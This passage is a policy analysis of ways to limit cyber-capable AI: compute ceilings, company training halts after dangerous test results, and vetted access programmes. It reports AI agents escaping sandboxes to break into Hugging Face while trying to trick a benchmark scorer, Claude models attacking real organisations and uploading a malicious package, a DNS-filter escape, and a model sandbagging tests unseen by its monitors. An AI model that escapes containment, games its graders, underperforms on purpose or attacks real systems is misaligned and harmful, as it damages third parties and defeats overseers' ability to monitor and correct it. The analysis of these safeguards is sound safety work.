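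A ceiling with a military exemption could still slow the arrival of stronger open-weight models and commercial services, and so delay criminals who depend on them. Its purpose, like that of the June order, would be to limit proliferation, but it would bind companies in every member state. It would do little about attacks by governments, including those on power grids and payment systems, which account for much of the economic case for a ceiling.

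## Halting training when tests find dangerous cyber skill

A company can halt its own training whenever it chooses, without the agreement between governments that a ceiling on training compute needs. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when tests suggested that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. The halt gave the company time to strengthen its safeguards, but Astra kept the skill and went on sale within four weeks. OpenAI also stopped training twice that year because its models had broken out of the environments where it trained and tested them.

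### How a halt differs from a ceiling

| | Training-compute ceiling | OpenAI's capability-triggered halt |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Number of operations | Hacking tests and experts' assessments |
| Timing | Before training starts | During development, once there is a model to test |
| Decision-maker | Governments, by agreement | The company's leaders |
| What stops | Every run above the limit | Work on the dangerous model that lacks adequate safeguards |
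| How work resumes | Governments raise the limit | The company decides that its safeguards reduce the risk enough |

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. The company's framework does not give anyone outside OpenAI a vote.

A halt restricts less development than a ceiling on training compute because developers can keep training large models that turn out to be harmless. They can also resume work on a dangerous model once they have secured it. But someone has to build the model before anyone can test it, and in 2026 the testing caused harm.

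### Break-ins during training and testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this server as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

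The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They misunderstood the scorer, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

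Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI's security staff did not get the alert that led them to the agents until 19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

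The behaviour began during a reinforcement learning run, when agents left their first note on the server on 12 May. They reached the internet two weeks later. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related server failure in July did not know about the message board.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. These models did not have to escape, because the outside partner that built the tests had accidentally left them connected to the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they had no access.

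In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack after it identified the systems as real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran the scenario.

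Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

Cyber skill is dangerous even before a model is released. Hacking exercises reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and developers switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability. They also run the exercises a huge number of times. Suppose a model tries to break out in one run out of 10,000. A safety test of 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of including no attempts, but 200,000 runs during training would include about 20.

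A model's behavior matters as well as its skill. In a later simulation based on ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was comparable in scale to Sol, which OpenAI rated High. Halting training only at the Critical level would therefore probably not have prevented the intrusion, and a ceiling would have prevented it only if it ruled out models of Sol's size.

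### What OpenAI stopped, and why

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | Paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and some training for two weeks | Security failure |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra's skill |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause and kept its largest planned run on hold | Both |
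| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New security requirements in place |
| 1–3 September | Confirmed the Critical rating, then released Astra | Judged the safeguards adequate |
| Late September | Paused training of its latest models | Another escape |
| 23 October | Announced that training had resumed | Tighter isolation |

The halt of 7 August is the clearest example of work stopping because of test results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had decided the night before that it could not rule out the Critical rating. OpenAI let Astra work continue where the stricter controls were already in place, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said the company had voluntarily told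 the administration about the delay.

OpenAI gave less consistent reasons for pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible rating. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after that incident to harden its training infrastructure. The later account is more specific and suggests that the pause was mainly a response to the security failure.

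The pause led to new rules, under which staff are expected to stop the run if they receive a top-priority alarm and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers.

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The new system's monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but its automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

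OpenAI announced its second pause a few days later. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. TechSpot reports that OpenAI linked the pause to the escape of 20 September in its incident report. On either account, the company was responding to what its models had done, not to a new test of hacking skill.

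Training resumed about four weeks later, after OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before the restart, the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among the models' findings. Testing containment before a restart is a better check than waiting for an accident. OpenAI said in September that it expected to have to pause again.

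### Proposals for binding or shared halts

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the companies' pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

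Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

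This plan would take the final decision away from the company. The waiting period is less relevant to hacking because it limits how a developer uses its own model. It would not necessarily delay the model's release or keep it from attackers. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. But a law confined to frontier developers would apply mainly to Anthropic and its largest rivals, although large companies can afford inspectors more easily than small ones.

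Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, made a different proposal on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

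perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Inspectors could check a perplexity limit during pre-training without having the model attack anything. Better pre-training methods also would not weaken the limit as they would a compute ceiling, because a developer who found a way to reach the same perplexity with a third of the operations would still have to stop there.

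Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on this kind of measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer might make a model worse at predicting the test text without removing its useful skills. He also thinks a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

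Kaplan's company would be subject to the limit, but his objections are convincing when applied to hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at building exploits through extra post-training, and perplexity, which measures text prediction, might not have reflected most of that improvement. OpenAI's agents also began getting around their sandboxes during reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit on its own could therefore encourage developers to do more of this training, which most needs monitoring.

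### Weaknesses of a halt

By the time a test finds a dangerous skill, the model already exists. A thief could steal it, or it could break out, as the agents at OpenAI did. A low enough ceiling on training compute would prevent developers from training such a model, at least until methods improved, but a ceiling near today's frontier would be too high because models trained with that much compute already have the skill.

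A developer could reduce this risk by halting early, for instance when a model reaches half the time horizon it considers dangerous. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, as in AISI's trend, the developer would have about that much warning. But progress can be too sudden for this margin, as with Mythos Preview's jump in exploit building.

Companies also judge their own test results. This self-assessment has some value, since OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating and delayed the release at some cost. But outsiders had little say in whether OpenAI was ready to restart training. Greenblatt says the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) quotes a Reuters report in which two people familiar with OpenAI's wider investigation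 said company lawyers had shaped it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged deeper investigation.

Outsiders may not know that a company has paused. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic as saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that after the July incidents the company had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning. Inspectors could check whether a large training run exceeded a compute ceiling much more easily than they could check a company's private judgement that its safeguards were adequate.

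Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test could not measure the full extent of its skill. The highest level in OpenAI's framework is Critical, so later models may start above the last threshold that could trigger a halt. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs an approach beyond the current framework.

A model might also hide its skill. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors detecting it. Researchers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this isn't evidence that Astra concealed anything on its own. But it means low scores may become less reassuring as models improve. A compute ceiling avoids this problem because counting the operations used in training doesn't require testing the model. However, a ceiling has to be lowered repeatedly as training methods improve, whereas tests can trigger a halt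 however little compute a dangerous model took to train.

Competition is the hardest problem for a company acting alone. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe. After OpenAI's September pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead.

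A pause of two to four weeks uses only a small part of a four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight developers, but a halt that lasted until someone found a reliable way to control such models could use up all of it. A ceiling would bind every developer in the countries that signed, but governments would have to negotiate it first, whereas OpenAI could act on Astra overnight. OpenAI ended its halt by releasing Astra with limits on who could use its most advanced security functions, so much of the protection against misuse now depends on those limits.

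## Restricting who may use the strongest security functions

Under OpenAI's vetted access system, anyone could buy Astra, but only users the company had checked could use its strongest security functions. Anthropic has a similar system. Vetted access is meant to give defenders a head start with a dangerous model that already exists, whereas a low ceiling on training compute is meant to prevent one from being built.

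### How a user gets approved

Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) must first prove their identity, then describe their security work. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations also give their registration details. A company that wants its staff to practise attacking its own systems must name the team, confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance, and attest to precautions such as background checks and company-controlled devices.

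The provider also has to decide which requests need approval. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two restricted categories. Anthropic prohibits writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk, even for approved users. It classes exploiting vulnerabilities and building attack tools as "dual use" because defenders do these things too, and blocks them by default but allows them for approved users. Everyday work such as reviewing code or patching a known flaw needs no approval.

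OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated system for screening messages and replies. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns hacking or biology. If it does, a second model, trained on OpenAI's rules, assigns the reply to a category and blocks it if the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns of activity inside Astra while it writes. A suspicious pattern pauses the output until another check clears it.

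The company can relax these filters for approved users or give them a version of the model trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for an exploit of a published flaw in React, which many websites use. The standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding vulnerable versions. With approved access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the less restricted version, also prepared that attack.

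The user did not say in the request who owned the website, and a model cannot reliably find out. OpenAI was therefore relying on its earlier check of the user, which matters much more here than it does for an ordinary customer.

Approval also brings closer monitoring. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. Monitoring matters because an attacker can divide an operation into innocent-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did. OpenAI also plans for attackers who spread the steps across several accounts or take over an approved user's account.

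If a company sees signs of abuse, it can reduce or remove access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) also lists milder steps, such as lowering usage limits or requiring a new login. This control is an advantage over publishing a model's parameters, which nobody can take back. But withdrawing access does not delete an exploit that the user has already saved.

### Why favour some defenders over others

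Policy researchers call this strategy differential access. They argue that developers have usually decided whether to release a hacking skill by considering how criminals might misuse it, but not which defenders could use it safely. If a developer withholds the skill from everyone, attackers may still get something similar by stealing a model or waiting for an open-weight one. Defenders who obey the rules would then face attacks they could not prepare for.

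The strategy has three levels. For low-risk skills, developers should promote access, for example by subsidising defenders who would not otherwise use them. For riskier skills, they should manage access by checking users and controlling which functions each one gets. For the most dangerous skills, such as those that would give an ordinary group the abilities of a state, they should deny access by default and make exceptions for only a few defenders.

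Developers then have to choose which defenders to favour, based mainly on how securely a defender can handle the capability and how many other people depend on that defender. A company that maintains a widely used operating system does well on both. A small water utility may be critical to its town but have no staff who could run such a model safely, so it would do better to use a service run by someone who can. Independent researchers may have no important systems of their own, but they can protect millions of people by reporting flaws in open-source software.

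Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues expected powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought careless releases could help attackers more at first. They hoped a limited release would let defenders secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

### The programmes of 2026

Project Glasswing was close to denial by default. When it began on 7 April 2026, Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

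On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. A week later the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 redirected some high-risk security questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

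On 6 October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to applicants at three levels:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit building | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and payment networks | Organisations | 25 |

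Glasswing's members moved to the highest level, where Anthropic and the US government review new applications together. Anthropic aims to answer applicants for the lowest level within two days and applicants for Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team Access reviews were taking longer because of high demand.

OpenAI admitted more people from the start. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it announced that it would soon offer tiered access to qualifying defenders. By April 2026, according to Neowin, it was opening a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. That month OpenAI argued against limiting such models to very few partners, on the grounds that attackers would not wait and that existing models were already useful to them.

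GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had trained the preview mainly to refuse less, not to be much better at hacking. An updated version in June scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Approved users mostly gained permission to use a skill that the public model already had.

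In August, OpenAI reorganised this access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red is for people who build exploits or test systems by attacking them, and offers models trained specifically for security, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) adds that individual members had to use hardware security keys from 1 September.

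OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting on 3 September with a limited set of Daybreak organisations, which at first had the same safeguards as everyone else. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access to Daybreak Blue later.

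### How much the restrictions hold back

OpenAI's tests show a large difference between what Astra does for the public and what it does for approved users. The table gives the share of requests that Astra completed:

| Request | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Act as an attacker in a security test | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more dangerous requests, such as bypassing logins or chaining several exploits. Daybreak Red raises the completion rate on these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue and 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

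These figures come from OpenAI's own tests and measure how often a model helps with a request as written, but a determined attacker would reword the request. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way to defeat its safeguards and did not find one, according to Claims Journal (2026). People can still sometimes bypass safeguards of this kind.

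The low completion rates also hinder legitimate security research. An independent researcher without approval will get almost no help from Astra in proving that a flaw is real, and maintainers are less likely to act on a report without proof. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Anthropic also expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

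Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos and Fable models, which is encouraging, but it can count only the misuse it notices. Attackers also had less reason to break into a vetted programme while ordinary models were good enough for most of their work.

### How long the skill stayed scarce

Rivals caught up with Mythos Preview faster on some skills than on others. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after Glasswing began, matched Mythos Preview's first results on The Last Ones but was much worse at building browser exploits. OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.5's riskier functions, so a criminal could not get everything Anthropic was withholding by switching to it.

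Kimi K3.1 Pro was a bigger setback for vetted access, because it is an open-weight model that anyone can run without approval. Moonshot released it about six months after Glasswing began, and its intrusion skill was close to that of Mythos 5. In early June, Anthropic had predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. OpenAI and Moonshot each had one in less than five.

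Six months is long enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but much too short to replace old equipment in a factory or hospital. The delay was also most useful to organisations that Anthropic had admitted early, since a company that gained access in October had almost no head start.

Each new closed model can introduce capabilities that, for a time, only approved users have. Astra can do things that no open-weight model has matched, so its approved users have an advantage now, even though Glasswing's original advantage has largely gone. Vetted access can therefore keep defenders a few months ahead for as long as closed developers stay in front and keep restricting their best models.

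### Who gets left out, and who decides

By June, about 200 organisations had joined Glasswing, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The October programme is much more open, but small organisations may not have the time to apply or anyone who can use such a model.

Both companies are trying to reach these organisations indirectly. OpenAI plans to work through security vendors and other intermediaries that already protect small hospitals, schools and water utilities. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot talk to the model, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announces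 $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

Giving people results instead of the model seems the most promising way to widen access, because it requires much less trust in each user. Price is also becoming less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

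Indirect access does less for countries that the companies or the US government distrust. OpenAI intends to extend access to "trusted democratic allies and partners" and to restrict it in high-risk jurisdictions. A foreign electricity company that wants Anthropic's highest level of access must pass a review involving the US government, whose export order cut off foreign users in June. Poorer countries may face no formal ban, but they have fewer certified testers and established security firms that could meet the requirements. Their hospitals run much of the same software as hospitals elsewhere, so they benefit from shared patches, but there may be nobody searching for flaws in the systems that only they use.

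Axios objects that AI companies now help decide which security firms can compete. A testing firm without access may lose customers to a firm that has it, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Anthropic also sells its own code-scanning service. Outside firms can apply to build defensive products on its models, but Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers write their own instructions to a model with reduced safeguards. This rule has a good safety reason, but it also limits potential competitors.

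Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from rejected applicants. It would still have to judge whether an applicant's purpose is defensive, and identity checks would not be enough, since an intelligence agency with an offensive purpose may have valid documents.

Admitting more organisations also gives attackers more accounts to target. If attackers took over an account at one in every 200 approved organisations each year, a programme with 200 members would have one such case a year on average, and a programme with 200,000 would have 1,000. The companies can lower the rate with security keys and monitoring, but the programme that helps the most defenders will probably also let the most attackers in.

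Vetted access offers no protection if someone steals the model's parameters or a rival publishes an equally capable model, because the company's filters would not apply. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra and limits who can reach them, which makes theft harder.

The laboratory also keeps the full capability for itself. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. When Glasswing began, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so the company knew of thousands of ways to attack other people's software. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them so that outsiders can later check what it knew, but they still had to trust it not to misuse or lose the details.

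OpenAI monitors its own use of Astra and at first let only some staff use the model. These rules are sensible, but the company wrote them and enforces them itself. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during the developers' own testing, so no check on customers would have prevented them.

### Compared with a compute ceiling

| | Ceiling near today's frontier | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | Larger training runs, for any purpose | Unapproved use of a closed model's strongest security functions |
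| How long it lasts | Perhaps a year for each threefold reduction in compute | About six months for Mythos Preview; a stronger closed model can start a new period |
| What it costs | Lost progress in programming, defence and everything else | Blocked security work, identity checks, monitoring and less privacy |
| Whose cooperation it needs | Governments of all countries with enough chips | Each developer of a strong model, including those that publish parameters |

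Vetted access sacrifices much less of a model's usefulness than a ceiling on training compute, because it restricts a small set of functions and leaves the rest available. A ceiling would deny everyone the better programming model. Under vetted access, a programmer with no interest in security can use Astra for ordinary work and seldom notice the restrictions, though OpenAI has warned that its safeguards may flag legitimate activity by mistake (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

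Vetted access is also quicker to set up. Anthropic went from about 50 selected organisations to a programme with open applications in six months, and needed no treaty to do so. A ceiling on training compute would work better against a state that trains its own models, if that state obeyed it, because an American company's vetting cannot restrict an intelligence agency that has its own model. A ceiling would also limit what the laboratories themselves can do, but only if it were low enough to rule out the models they want to build.

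### Whether a ceiling could buy time for access rules

Reviewers have more access applications than they can handle promptly, small organisations need intermediaries, and nobody has agreed on who should hear appeals. A ceiling on training compute could in principle delay the next level of hacking skill while companies and governments fix these problems, but it might shorten the head start that makes vetted access worthwhile.

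Suppose that a closed developer would reach the next level of skill in 6 months and an open-weight developer in 12. The figures in this table are invented, and count months from now:

| Policy | Approved defenders get the skill | Everyone gets it | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 6 | 12 | 6 months |
| Ceiling that slows only the largest developers | 11 | 12 | 1 month |
| Lower ceiling that slows everyone | 15 | 17 | 2 months |
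| No ceiling, but open-weight developers wait 6 months before publishing | 6 | 18 | 12 months |

A ceiling just above the compute that open-weight developers use would be the worst choice. Attackers would get the skill as soon as they would without a ceiling, but defenders would have it for five months less. A ceiling near today's frontier could easily have this effect, because open-weight developers would still be catching up beneath it.

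The lower ceiling makes attackers wait five months longer. Defenders could use those months to repair flaws that existing models have found, and companies could admit more defenders to their programmes. But defenders would then have the stronger model to themselves for only two months. Whether this exchange is good depends on whether defenders need repair time more than better tools for finding flaws. In 2026, maintainers mostly lacked repair time.

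Based on these numbers, delaying publication would help more, and it would not stop anyone from training a better programming model. Developers could use the delay to test an open-weight model's hacking skill and let defenders use it first through a vetted service. Moonshot's decision to remove security material before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that at least one Chinese developer will make some sacrifice to limit misuse. A binding delay would still need China's agreement, because most of the best open-weight models come from there.
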